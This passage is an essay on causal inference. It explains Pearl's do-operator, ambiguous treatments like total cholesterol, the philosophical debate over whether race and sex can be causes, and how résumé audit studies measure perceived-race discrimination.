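### Using the effect of something nobody can set

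If nobody can carry out do(x), why would anyone want to know its effect? Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, answers that it tells us about actions people can take. Let I be such an action, X the variable it works through and Y the outcome. Then

E[Y | do(I)] = Σ P(x | do(I)) E[Y | do(x)]

For each value of X, the formula multiplies the probability that the action leads to that value by the average outcome that value would cause, then adds up the products.

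Pearl uses a cigarette tax as an example but gives no numbers. Suppose smoking would give people a 15% chance of lung cancer, not smoking would give them a 1% chance, and the tax cuts the proportion of smokers from 30% to 20%. The lung cancer rate then falls from (0.3 × 0.15) + (0.7 × 0.01) = 0.052 to (0.2 × 0.15) + (0.8 × 0.01) = 0.038. The government cannot directly set whether people smoke, but it can use the effect of smoking to predict what the tax will do. It could also use the same two cancer risks to predict the effect of an advertising ban, once it knew how many people the ban would stop from smoking.

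The effect of X also limits what an action can achieve through X. In this example, ending smoking would reduce the cancer rate by 0.042, so a policy that reduced the rate by more would also have to work in some other way. If smoking had no effect on cancer, taxing cigarettes could not prevent cancer by reducing smoking. In his 2018 paper, Pearl makes the same point about a miracle drug for obesity. If you knew that obesity had no effect on anything you cared about, you would have no reason to buy a drug whose only benefit was to reduce it.

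The formula holds only if the action has no side effects on the outcome. It would fail if the government spent the tax revenue on removing asbestos from old houses, because that would prevent lung cancer without changing how many people smoke. X and Y must also have no unmeasured common causes. Suppose a gene makes it harder to give up smoking and also makes smoking more dangerous. The people who quit because of the tax would then mostly be those with less to gain, and cancer would fall by less than the formula predicts. Pearl shows that in a linear model, where a given change in X has the same effect on everyone, one can multiply the action's effect on X by X's effect on Y even if X and Y have unmeasured common causes.

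All this concerns variables that nobody can set directly. In a footnote, Pearl leaves the ambiguity of compound treatments to another paper, and the cholesterol example shows why that omission matters. Suppose a trial with the 70/30 mix finds that 50 extra points of cholesterol raise the risk by 0.02. A company then develops a drug that adds 50 points entirely as HDL. Anyone who used the trial's figure in the formula would predict that the drug raises the risk by 0.02, but it actually lowers the risk by 0.05. Side effects cannot explain the error, because the drug changes only cholesterol. The formula works again if x is a pair of numbers, one for LDL and one for HDL.

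A wrong prediction like this can at least reveal a fault in the model. Pearl proposes testing claims about do(x) indirectly, by randomising an action that people can take and comparing the result with what the model implies. He likens this to the discovery of Neptune through its pull on Uranus. A trial of the new drug would refute the prediction, but it wouldn't by itself show whether researchers had overlooked a side effect or treated two kinds of cholesterol as one.

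### How much detail is enough

In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Jan Vandenbroucke, Alex Broadbent and Neil Pearce object to Hernán's demand for detail. They argue that an hour of strenuous exercise a day is ambiguous too, because people could run, cycle, box or play rugby, and these might have very different effects on mortality. It is also unclear where the demand would end, and a researcher who had to settle every such question first could never begin. Whether "running" is specific enough depends on whether sprinting differs from middle-distance running, which in turn depends on whether sprinting 100 metres differs from sprinting 200.

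The three critics recommend "pragmatic pluralism", or using whichever concept of causation suits the problem. They think that asking which intervention someone has in mind is sometimes helpful and sometimes irrelevant. Pearce and Vandenbroucke's *Educational note* (2019) later divided causes into events, states that people can modify, and states that they cannot.

Rhian Daniel and two co-authors replied, in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, that researchers need to give sufficient detail, not endless detail. They consider "had she not inherited the BRCA1 mutation" specific enough, because we can imagine her other genes and her surroundings at conception staying the same. They consider a change in BMI too ambiguous unless the researcher says more. They also acknowledge that the more narrowly researchers define a treatment, the more likely it is that some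 kinds of people in their data never received it, leaving no treated people of those kinds for comparison.

This reply answers the regress better than it answers the charge of a double standard. A researcher can stop adding detail once she has good reason to think that more would not change the outcome. But that applies to obesity as much as to exercise, so the objection to obesity needs evidence that its versions lead to different outcomes, not just that it has several.

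Daniel and her co-authors also suggest a way to interpret existing obesity studies. If researchers have dealt with confounding, their estimate can describe a complicated hypothetical change that shifts many features related to obesity at once, in the proportions found in the population. They think this is of limited use for immediate policy but can contribute to scientific understanding. The 61% figure in Spirtes and Scheines's population has a similar meaning: it is the rate of heart disease we would expect if everyone got a medium total through a lottery that gave each combination its natural share.

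Broadbent and colleagues still wanted to know what makes an intervention well-defined. VanderWeele offered an answer in 2018 in *eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework”*. By his criterion, setting X to x is well-defined for a given outcome and population if, for each person, X = x together with the state of the universe and the laws of nature implies a unique outcome or a unique probability distribution over outcomes. Nobody has to be able to carry out the change, so a different version of a gene can qualify.

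Suppose a town's temperature had been 30 degrees instead of 40. The wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might have had to differ too, and they could have differed in several ways with different results. VanderWeele therefore regards this change as ambiguous until someone specifies more. Human actions can be ambiguous for the same reason. "Take pill A" is not well-defined if taking it in the morning has a different effect from taking it in the evening. How much must be specified also depends on the outcome, because a change too vague to determine someone's exact blood pressure might still determine whether it is above 130.

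Pearl objects that the temperature case is no problem for the do-operation, which would hold the wind and air pressure fixed and change only the temperature. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because VanderWeele's definition allows a researcher to remove ambiguity by specifying the rest of the world, and holding everything else fixed is one way to do that. It doesn't help with total cholesterol, though, because nobody can hold both LDL and HDL fixed while changing their sum.

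VanderWeele's definition requires that there be a determinate effect to find. Dong's also requires that researchers be able to find it with the intervention they have. Separating the two requirements helps to show what further evidence would settle a dispute. Total cholesterol has no determinate effect on heart disease, so better trials of total cholesterol would not solve the problem. Obesity may have no determinate effect on mortality if excess fat tissue causes disease in very different ways in different people. Dong leaves it to physiologists to establish whether it does, but finds nothing in Hernán and Taubman's argument that answers the question. If the effect is determinate, researchers still have to separate it from the side effects of diet and exercise.

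Dong doesn't think researchers should always choose the most detailed variables. A broad variable is often easier to measure and covers more cases. Someone forecasting a country's death rate over several decades may do better with obesity than with a long list of eating and exercise habits. Ecologists face a similar choice with biodiversity. Two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently, but ecologists can still study the effect of diversity by comparing habitats whose species interact similarly.

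### Splitting, naming and checking

Researchers can remove an ambiguity by splitting the variable into its parts. If they replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL, every row of the first table describes a different intervention with its own definite effect. But they need data on both parts, and the parts may be mixtures too. According to an encyclopaedia entry that Pearl reprints, smaller LDL particles contribute more to the disease process that leads to heart attacks. Two people with the same LDL might therefore still differ in risk. Splitting is harder for a variable like race, because people disagree about what its parts are.

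A researcher can also specify the action more precisely. "Starting breastfeeding", an example from *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, covers mothers who stop early, mothers who continue for at least three months, babies who also get formula, and babies who drink breast milk from a bottle. A researcher could instead study the effect of feeding a baby only breast milk for three months. The answer would be clearer and easier for a mother to act on, but less informative about other ways of feeding a baby. Similarly, a trial of one diet measures the effect of that diet, and researchers need something like Pearl's formula to apply the result to another diet.

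The remaining option is to show that the versions do not differ in their effect on the outcome. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, consistency doesn't require everyone to have the same version of an exposure, only that the variation make no meaningful difference to its effect. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with a second set of numbers, in which people with a medium total have a 30% risk of heart disease whichever combination they have. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease in their example is still indefinite, because that disease affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL.

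Data can sometimes help tell these cases apart, even if nobody has measured LDL or HDL. When only total cholesterol matters, people with the same total should have the same rate of heart disease whether or not they have the disease that HDL causes. In the second set of numbers, the rate among people with a medium total is 30% in both groups. In the first set, it is 36% among those who have the other disease and 77% among those who don't. Such a gap suggests ambiguity but doesn't prove it, because a hidden common cause of the two diseases could also produce one. Spirtes and Scheines had no general method for detecting ambiguity from data.

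Doctors can directly compare drugs that lower blood pressure through different mechanisms, such as diuretics, calcium channel blockers and angiotensin antagonists. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports that lowering blood pressure generally has the desired benefits, whichever of these drugs a patient takes and whatever caused the high pressure. This is good evidence that doctors can speak of the effect of blood pressure without naming a drug. If a new drug lowered blood pressure just as much but prevented far fewer strokes, they would have to find out whether the drug was doing some separate harm or whether "blood pressure" referred to more than one thing.

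## The argument that race and gender cannot be causes

Disputes about blood pressure and cholesterol assume that a patient's level could have been different, but some statisticians deny that a person's race or sex could have been. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), Holland argued that a student's schooling can be a cause of her test score but that her race and gender cannot. He and Donald Rubin had coined the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this view. Pearl complains that the motto became a "mantra" and led some researchers to forbid calling sex or race a cause.

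### Holland's argument step by step

Holland calls whatever a treatment acts on a unit. A unit can be a person, a household or a plot of land. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The effect of a cause on a unit is the difference between two potential outcomes of that same unit, Y(1) − Y(0).
2. Both potential outcomes exist only if the unit could have received either treatment.
3. Race and sex are attributes, and nobody could have had a different race or sex and still been the same person.
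4. For each person, then, only one of the two potential outcomes exists, so race and sex have no effects.
5. Something that has no effects in this sense is not a cause.

Holland supports step 3 only briefly, saying that for an attribute to change, the unit would have to change "and no longer be the same unit". Holland also argues more formally that attributes have no effects, because an attribute is a function that gives each unit a single value, so no unit ever has both of the values that the comparison requires. But this is equally true of treatments. Each patient in a trial gets either the drug or the placebo, and the drug has a definable effect only because each patient could have got the other one. The formal argument therefore adds no support for step 3.

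Holland compares three explanations for a woman's good exam result: she is a woman, she studied, and her teacher coached her. Coaching is clearly a cause in Holland's sense. Studying is a hard case, because an experimenter could stop her from studying but could not make her study voluntarily. "Because she is a woman" can only mean that women did better than men on the exam, which is an association. By the same reasoning, the arrow from race to school in the rejected applicant's graph is meaningless rather than false.

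Race can still matter to a causal study on this view. Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, recommends asking whether the effect of some other cause differs between racial groups. If coaching raised Black students' scores by 30 points and white students' by 10, coaching would be the cause, and we would use race to describe who benefited more. Health researchers often use sex in this way. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* describes how the experts behind the UK's alcohol guidelines reviewed the effects of drinking in men and women separately, without needing to ask what would have happened to the men had they been women, and then recommended the same limits for both.

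### Causes without individual effects

*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi 2013) rejects step 5, the assumption that every cause has a well-defined effect on individuals. Holland had said that a pupil's achievement in primary school cannot cause her choice of secondary school, because it is hard to see how achievement could be a treatment in an experiment. Marcellesi finds this not credible, since achievement helps determine which schools will admit her, and thinks it more reasonable to conclude that potential outcomes cannot represent every cause. Marcellesi adds that some methods of causal inference, such as the sociologist Charles Ragin's qualitative comparative analysis, don't define effects by counterfactuals.

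Holland could reply that an experimenter might alter the grades a school sees, which would make the reported grade a treatment. This would support a causal claim about reported grades, but not the original claim about achievement.

In a 2014 commentary titled "Race and sex are causes", the philosophers Clark and Madelyn Glymour defend that claim. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, lists them among those who think race can be a cause without being manipulable. *The formal approach* calls the controversy "something of a storm in a teacup", because philosophers ask whether an exposure is a cause of a disease, while epidemiologists want to know how large its effect is. Someone can accept that sex is a cause of breast cancer and still not know what it would mean to say that a particular man's risk would be 100 times higher had he been a woman.

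This distinction weakens Holland's conclusion, but the conclusion still matters for empirical studies. If step 4 is right, a study that reports the average effect of race on wages is averaging quantities that don't exist, even if race is a cause in some broad sense.

Marcellesi also argues that we need race as a cause in order to explain discrimination. Imagine a society with a single employer, who pays members of group A 30% less than members of group B with the same job, degrees, experience and skills. The obvious explanation of an A worker's low pay is that she is an A and the employer thinks As' work is worth less. Rubin and the legal scholar James Greiner would instead cite the employer's perception of her race. Marcellesi asks what causes that perception, if race itself causes nothing. The position can be awkward to maintain. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination*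 (2004) accepts that nobody can directly manipulate race, yet, as Marcellesi points out, it defines racial discrimination as differential treatment "on the basis of race".

### What could have been different about a person

Step 2 requires that the unit could have received either treatment. Marcellesi thinks Holland conflates two kinds of possibility here. A potential outcome requires that a different state of affairs be possible, not that an experiment could bring it about. Marcellesi suggests the motto "No causation without counterfactual states" instead.

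Whether a person could have been of another race depends on what race is. Many philosophers accept Saul Kripke's view that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm. This implies that the applicant could not have had different biological parents, but it leaves open whether those parents could have been of another race. Step 3 therefore requires both that race is inherited and that her ancestors could not have been of another race. The second claim is plausible if race is biological, but not if it depends on how a society sorts people. Under different laws or census rules, the same two parents might not have counted as Black, and then neither would their daughter.

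If race is a social classification, the step looks false. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a conference paper, argues that under a broad range of social constructionist views, it is coherent to ask what would have happened had someone's race been different, and that asking this does not require believing in racial essences or discredited biology.

Passing is a real example of such a change. Suppose the applicant has light skin and moves to a city where everyone assumes she is white. She is still the same woman, with the same ancestors and childhood. If race is how other people classify her, her race has changed, but if race is ancestry, she is a Black woman whom people wrongly believe to be white. Either way, the question of how employers in the new city would treat her has an answer.

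Adoption changes a child's upbringing. A Black baby adopted by a white couple may get the neighbourhood and schools of a white family, while teachers and employers still classify her as Black. She is still the same child, so her upbringing could have been different even if her ancestry could not. A researcher can therefore ask about the effects of upbringing without settling what race is.

Marcellesi goes further and describes an experiment in which race itself is the treatment. It assumes that a person's race is a function of biological and environmental factors, including culture. Thirty days after conception, researchers would randomly assign both kinds of factors to a group of embryos, using genetic engineering for the biological ones and swapping embryos between mothers for the environmental ones. The experiment would be deeply unethical and is beyond present technology, but Holland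 allows experiments that are impossible for ethical or practical reasons. Marcellesi sees no law of nature or logic that rules it out.

The experiment does not work if race is ancestry, as Marcellesi admits, because the embryos keep their biological parents. It also has a problem that Marcellesi doesn't discuss. One embryo assigned to be Black might go to a surgeon's family in Atlanta and another to an unemployed mother in rural Mississippi, and the two children could have very different lives. The experiment would measure the average effect of whatever mixture of genes and families the researchers chose, much as a cholesterol trial measures the effect of one mixture of LDL and HDL. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2014) describes a similar joint effect of a person's skin colour, her parents' skin colour, her genetic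 background and her cultural context. The paper presents this as a stronger interpretation of race effects, which requires that one could hypothetically change all these things and adequately control for confounding.

For sex, the candidate for an essential property is a chromosome. A child's chromosomal sex depends on whether the sperm carried an X or a Y, so on Kripke's view a couple's daughter could not have been a boy, because the boy would have come from a different sperm. The SRY gene may offer a way round this. It is on the Y chromosome and normally starts the development of testes, and people who have a Y chromosome but no working SRY gene usually develop female bodies. The same egg and sperm could therefore have produced either kind of body, depending on one gene. A change to SRY is about as specific as the BRCA1 mutation, which *The formal approach* accepts as a well-specified change.

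### The lottery at conception

The effect of sex is also easier to estimate in practice than the effect of race. In places where parents don't select the sex of their children, rich and poor families have boys and girls in nearly the same proportions. If adults who were born male earn more on average than adults who were born female, differences in their parents' wealth can't be the reason. The gap measures the total effect of chromosomal sex, including the effects of how families, schools and employers respond to it.

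A baby's sex is not perfectly random. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Biological sex at birth isn’t random, study finds* reports that a study of more than 146,000 pregnancies among 58,000 US nurses linked a baby's sex to the mother's age, certain genes and the sex of older siblings. Jorge Chavarro, the senior author, said that parents who already have two or three girls are more likely than not to have another. A careful study would adjust for these factors, but they are minor compared with the differences between the families that Black and white children are born into.

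Treating the household as the unit, rather than the child, can satisfy Holland's requirements. A household remains the same household whether its first child is a boy or a girl, and an IVF clinic could run the experiment by randomly choosing whether to transfer a male or a female embryo. If the outcome is the child's income at 30, each household has two potential outcomes, and the effect of the child's sex is the difference between them. The experiment would still not show what a particular daughter would have earned as a son, because it compares two different children the couple might have had.

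Race is not assigned at random. A child's race depends on her parents' race, and her parents also pass on their wealth, neighbourhood and connections. A raw gap in income between Black and white adults therefore reflects both any effects of race during a person's life and what happened to her family before she was born.

Gender is a separate variable from chromosomal sex. It includes a person's own identity and the roles and expectations that a society attaches to being a man or a woman, all of which develop over a lifetime. Some of these are things that people undergo. If a school steers girls away from physics, an experimenter could in principle assign pupils to be steered or not, so the steering is a possible cause even by Holland's standard. But outside such an experiment, steering isn't randomly assigned, as sex is at conception. Parents with traditional views may choose such schools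 for their daughters and also discourage them from working. Their views would confound the relation between steering and pay, but not the one between sex and pay.

### Almost everything comes after race

If people have their race from birth, nearly everything a researcher can measure about them comes later and may result from it. *Does race have confounders?* (Loux and Wankum, 2026) notes that many standard covariates in studies of race and health, such as education, income and existing illnesses, are mediators rather than confounders. Adjusting for them leaves only a direct effect, which understates the total harm if the direct and indirect effects are both harmful.

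Adjustment can also give the wrong figure for the direct effect. In the made-up model of the applicant, white children get into a selective school if their family circumstances, U, are at least 1, while Black children need at least 2. Suppose that U is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in both groups and, as a change to the model, that each point of U adds 4 points to an applicant's score, perhaps because families with better circumstances can arrange internships. Among applicants who attended selective schools, U averages 2 for white applicants and 2.5 for Black applicants. A researcher who compares only these applicants finds that the Black applicants score 2 points lower. The software takes 4 points from every applicant with a typically Black name, but half of that penalty is hidden because Black applicants needed better family circumstances to get into the same schools.

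*The formal approach* describes the same mechanism in studies of smoking in pregnancy. If an underweight baby's mother doesn't smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, possibly a birth defect much more dangerous than smoking. Comparing only underweight babies can therefore make smoking look less harmful than it is.

Real confounders of race have to come from before birth. Loux and Wankum identify the parent's race as the root confounder. *Reply to: "Does race have confounders?"* (2026) objects that nobody can say which variables are confounders until the researcher has stated a question. For example, a researcher could ask how changing one person's race today would affect their health if the accumulated history of racism stayed the same. The reply suggests that this effect would be largely due to contemporary racism, and that parental race, historical racism and the way society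 constructs racial groups all confound it.

### Tolbert's case for suspending judgement

Tolbert asks whether we have good enough reason to believe that race is a cause, leaving open whether it is one. Tolbert's answer, called causal agnosticism, rests on two premises: it is reasonable to withhold judgement about a causal hypothesis that has many unmeasured confounders, and every hypothesis that race causes some outcome has many of them. Tolbert uses "confounding" broadly, to include failures of positivity and ambiguous variables.

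Positivity is the condition that each group occurs at every level of the variables a researcher adjusts for. If A is race and X stands for those variables, P(A = a | X = x) must be above zero for each race a and every value x found in the population. Extreme inequality can break this condition. The table describes 1,200 job applicants in an invented town.

| Family wealth | White applicants | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants | Black applicants interviewed |
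|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 120 | 20% | 300 | 10% |
| Lower middle | 240 | 30% | 90 | 20% |
| Upper middle | 260 | 40% | 10 | 30% |
| Highest | 180 | 60% | 0 | no data |

At each of the three lower levels of wealth, Black applicants are 10 percentage points less likely than white applicants to get an interview. At the highest level, there are no Black applicants to compare with the white applicants. A researcher could assume that the gap there is also 10 points, but that figure would come from the assumption, not the data.

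A cell may be empty by chance, in which case a larger sample might fill it, or because the structure of society rules out the combination. Tolbert gives the example of the American South before the Civil War, where slavery kept Black people out of privileged positions. No sample of that society would contain enslaved people who held such positions.

Tolbert sees a dilemma here for the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who holds that societies create races by placing groups in a hierarchy. The more rigid the hierarchy, the less the groups overlap, and the less anyone can learn about the effects of race. Tolbert suggests that this is a reason for reparations, since a more equal society would make them easier to study.

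The objection that race is ambiguous resembles the one about total cholesterol. "Black" covers both recent Nigerian immigrants, whom immigration rules may have selected for their education, and Americans whose ancestors were enslaved and whose families were later deprived of property. Tolbert thinks ancestry, immigration history and wealth may predict income more reliably than race does, and that researchers can study the effects of these components while withholding judgement about race as a whole.

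Tolbert credits Daniel Malinsky with a strong objection. Positivity has to hold only for variables that a researcher needs to adjust for, and a person's own wealth and neighbourhood are consequences of how society has racialised her. A good study of the total effect of race would therefore not adjust for them. It might adjust for age and gender, and its data would include both Black and white people at every age. On this view, the empty cell results from a mistake in the study's design.

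Tolbert answers that wealth and social position also help to form and maintain races, so causation runs in both directions. This is plausible for groups over centuries but not within one person's life. The poverty of Black Americans in 1900 may have helped to shape what being Black means today, but a woman's salary at 40 did not cause the race she was assigned at birth. Assigning each variable a time removes the circularity, and Malinsky is right that the woman's own salary should be left out.

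Tolbert can also use the dates to give a better reply. If "family wealth" in the table means her parents' wealth when she was born, it is not a consequence of her race and may well be a confounder, but the cell is still empty. The problem is worse for the parent's race, which Loux and Wankum say may be impossible to adjust for without violating positivity. Hardly any children of two Black parents are white, so only mixed families would offer much of a comparison.

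Even so, an empty cell does not always justify agnosticism. Suppose that parents' wealth is the only confounder in the town and that the percentages are exact. The highest level contains 15% of the applicants. If none of these people would get an interview as Black applicants, the average effect of race across the town is (0.85 × −10) + (0.15 × −60) = −17.5 percentage points. If all of them would, it is (0.85 × −10) + (0.15 × 40) = −2.5 points. The researcher doesn't know how large the effect is, but she knows that it is negative. If the highest level contained more than a fifth of the applicants, she could not tell even that from the same percentages. How much judgement to withhold therefore depends on how many people are in the empty cells, and Tolbert does not show that there are always enough to justify agnosticism.

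Tolbert's second premise is also very general, because it covers every outcome. Lifetime income has many causes that nobody has recorded, but an auditor can see every input to a score from software that reads only a name, a school and a work history. She may still be unsure which inputs to change, but not because of unmeasured confounding.

### The versions that survive

Holland's conclusion follows from a demanding account of race or sex combined with a demanding account of causes. If the applicant's race is an ancestry she could not have lacked, there is no fact about how she would have fared as a white woman. The same is true of chromosomal sex if a person could only have come from one particular sperm, and that sperm could not have carried different genes. The conclusion does not extend to her upbringing, how others classify her or a school's expectations of girls, all of which could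 have been different for the same person.

Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, defends a weaker version of the argument that does not depend on essential properties. Woodward argues that when a property seems impossible to manipulate, this is often a sign that causal claims about it are unclear and that other variables would better express what the speaker means. *The formal approach* shows how much the phrase "had they been Afro-Caribbean" can leave unclear. It does not specify whether these people would have been Afro-Caribbean from conception, whether they would have had different genes, or whether they would have grown up in their own white families or in similar Afro-Caribbean ones, and in what way those families would be similar. The examples of passing, adoption and the embryo experiment do not refute this version, because each replaces the vague phrase with a different and more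 definite change.

Woodward prefers such replacements for claims about discrimination and for claims that race causes low income or poor education, and recommends studying the specific economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage racial groups. Tolbert's agnosticism still holds as a warning about particular datasets. The warning is strongest for broad outcomes in very unequal societies, where the people needed for the comparison are missing.

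## Changing how race is perceived or signalled

A recruiter responds to what he believes an applicant's race to be, and that belief could have been different even if her race could not. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) therefore propose studying perceptions of race and sex instead of the traits themselves. They illustrate the idea with studies of race in death penalty decisions.

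### The recruiter's belief as the treatment

Applied to hiring, the proposal goes as follows:

1. The unit is the decision-maker. Y(1) and Y(0) are now two things that one recruiter might do with one file.
2. The treatment is the race the recruiter perceives. Y(1) is the recruiter's decision if he takes the applicant to be Black, and Y(0) is his decision if he takes her to be white.
3. The treatment begins when the recruiter first perceives her race. Whatever happened before then is background.

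Kohler-Hausmann (2019) reconstructs it this way in *Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Greiner sometimes calls the applicant the unit, but the comparison is still between two responses by the same recruiter.

Greiner and Rubin can accept Holland's premise that nobody could have had a different race and still been the same person, because they study perceived race. A recruiter who misreads a name is still the same recruiter, so both potential outcomes exist. Greiner and Rubin also keep Holland's rule that causes must be possible treatments.

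If the treatment starts when a recruiter reads the name, rather than at birth, a researcher can also adjust for different variables. Schooling and work history come after birth but before the recruiter reads the name, so the researcher can compare applicants with the same schooling and experience.

The timing also determines which variables a researcher should not adjust for. Greiner (2010), in *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal*, distinguishes a woman's years of education from the value an employer places on them. She finished her education before the employer knew of her, so researchers should compare her with men who have as many years. But the employer may value each year less because she is a woman. Adjusting for that valuation would hide the discrimination, much as adjusting for lung cancer would make smoking look less deadly.

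The outcome of a court case can depend on this distinction. In a suit over traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, an expert analysed 20,059 forms to estimate how being Latino affected whether a stopped driver was warned, cited or arrested. The judge objected that the expert had not accounted for factors such as the drivers' attitude to the police. Kohler-Hausmann points out that under Greiner and Rubin's approach it is risky to adjust for anything officers learn after making the stop, because an officer's view of a driver's attitude may depend on the driver's perceived ethnicity.

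The late start has a moral drawback. Greiner acknowledges in *Timing Is Everything* that it works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened earlier. The law usually excuses employers in this way. It may not excuse a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped their preferences.

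The method also needs a particular actor. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, accepts a jury or a single firm as the actor but rejects "the set of all employers in the United States", because there is no single moment when all employers perceive someone's race. The method therefore cannot estimate the effect of gender on salaries nationwide or the effect of a candidate's race on an election. A researcher can still test many employers one by one and average the results, because each employer has its own moment of perception.

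Greiner and Rubin's approach still has the problem of ambiguous treatments, but the ambiguity is now in perceived race. In Kohler-Hausmann's reconstruction, they assume that "Black" means the same thing to every decision-maker and that how each one came to perceive it doesn't matter. If a recruiter reacts differently to a name, a photograph and an accent, then "perceived as Black" has several versions and, like a rise in total cholesterol, no single effect.

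### What the résumé experiments randomised

Researchers can influence how a recruiter perceives an applicant's race by changing what the recruiter reads. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés names typical of white Americans and half names typical of Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so white names received 50% more callbacks. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that a better résumé also increased callbacks more for applicants with white names.

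Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the country's largest companies, randomising names and other characteristics. A distinctively Black name made employers 2.1 percentage points less likely to get in touch. The gap varied widely between companies, and the 20% with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

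In both experiments the researchers randomised the name on each application. They did not randomise race, since the applicants did not exist, or what employers believed. Some employers may not have noticed the name or may have misread it. Suppose that 80% of the employers who saw a Black name took the applicant to be Black, that no employer who saw a white name did, and that names had no other effect. Then the 3.2-point gap in the 2004 experiment came entirely from that 80%, among whom it averaged 4 points.

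Bertrand and Mullainathan chose recognisable names by combining birth records with a survey that asked people which race each name suggested (Weinberger 2023, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*). They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names but which respondents did not identify as such.

### What else a name conveys

Treating the gap as the effect of perceived race requires assuming that the name changes the employer's belief about race and affects the callback only through that belief. Greiner applies his approach to these résumés and acknowledges that the names "may also signal something else", but sets that problem aside.

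Social class is the most obvious other trait that the names could signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up the education of mothers in Massachusetts who had given their babies the names used in the experiment. On average across the women's names, about 92% of the mothers who chose the white names had finished high school, compared with 61% of those who chose the Black names. An employer who roughly knew this pattern could infer a poorer background from "Lakisha" than from "Emily".

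Choosing names that people recognise may make the problem worse. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), S. Michael Gaddis found that people were less likely to identify names as Black if they were popular with highly educated Black mothers (Jalen and Nia, for example) than with less educated ones (DaShawn and Tanisha). A researcher who keeps only the names most people recognise as Black will therefore tend to keep those that also suggest less education.

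The callbacks for individual names suggest that class was not the main reason for the gap in 2004. About 77% of the mothers who chose Aisha had finished high school, the highest figure among the Black women's names, yet Aisha had the lowest callback rate, at 2.2%. Latonya had a callback rate of 9.1%, though only 31% of the mothers who chose it had finished high school. If employers had been reacting mostly to class, we would expect Aisha to get more callbacks than Latonya. But each name appeared on only about 200 résumés, and employers may not know which mothers choose which names.

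If employers do infer class, they might do so in two ways. A recruiter might decide that an applicant is Black and then assume that she grew up poor. That assumption results from perceived race, so its influence on the callback is part of the effect of perceived race. Or the recruiter might associate the name itself with poor families, as he might with some white names. The name is then a fat-handed way of changing perceived race, because it also changes perceived class directly.

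Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter calls back 10% of applicants, but the rate falls by 2 percentage points if he thinks they are Black and by 1.2 points if he thinks they grew up poor. A name that makes him think both lowers the rate by 3.2 points, to 6.8%. The effect of perceived race is the full 3.2 points if he assumes poverty because he thinks the applicant is Black, but 2 points if he infers poverty directly from the name, and the callback rates are the same either way.

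A researcher could add white names that suggest poverty. In this example, those names would have a callback rate of 8.8%, 2 points from the rate for the Black names. That gap is correct if the recruiter infers class from the name itself, but too small if he infers it from race. The researcher therefore has to know how recruiters form their beliefs about class, or say which of the two effects she wants to measure. Leavitt cites ratings of names as evidence that names probably change more than the race recruiters perceive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, arguing that perceiving race often partly consists in perceiving other relevant features.

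### Names as signals of race

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger thinks Greiner and Rubin misdescribe these experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted to learn about racial discrimination, and names mattered to them only because names carry information about race. Weinberger calls what they did a signal manipulation.

Let C be a category such as race, N a signal of it such as a name, and Y the employer's response. In the simplest case, C affects N and N affects Y. The experimenter sets N to the value it would have had if C had been different, without changing C. For example, suppose an applicant has a certain name because she is Black. The experimenter replaces it with one she might plausibly have had if she were white, but "the applicant remains black", as Weinberger puts it.

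An ideal intervention on an applicant's name would cut it off from its usual causes, including race, and employers could learn nothing about race from a name unrelated to it. In a signal manipulation, the experimenter breaks the link between race and name within the experiment by choosing the name herself. But she chooses names that follow the usual association with race, and employers respond as though the link still held.

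If race also affects the outcome by other routes, the manipulation measures only its effect along the route through the signal. Let Q stand for the applicant's school and work history. The effect of having a white name is then

Y(Q(1), N(0)) − Y(Q(1), N(1))

Here Q(1) is the record she has as a Black applicant, and N(0) is the name she would have had as a white applicant. In the résumé-scoring model, this is the 4-point effect of the name. Swapping the name does not measure the rest of the total effect, which comes through school and work history.

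Weinberger's description also fits a study that relied on darkness to hide drivers' race, without making any driver appear to be of a different race. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared drivers whom police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, when officers can rarely see a driver's race before the stop. A larger racial disparity by day would be evidence that officers take race into account.

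### Does the perception have to be accurate?

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Weinberger (2021) agrees with Greiner and Rubin that a résumé experiment concerns what employers think, but objects to replacing race with perceived race. One objection is that the replacement raises irrelevant questions, since we can tell that a company discriminates without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them first noticed the applicant's race. Weinberger also asks what it would mean to manipulate a mental state. These are weak reasons to reject the proposal, because a researcher could treat the committee as a single decision-maker and measure time from when the application arrives.

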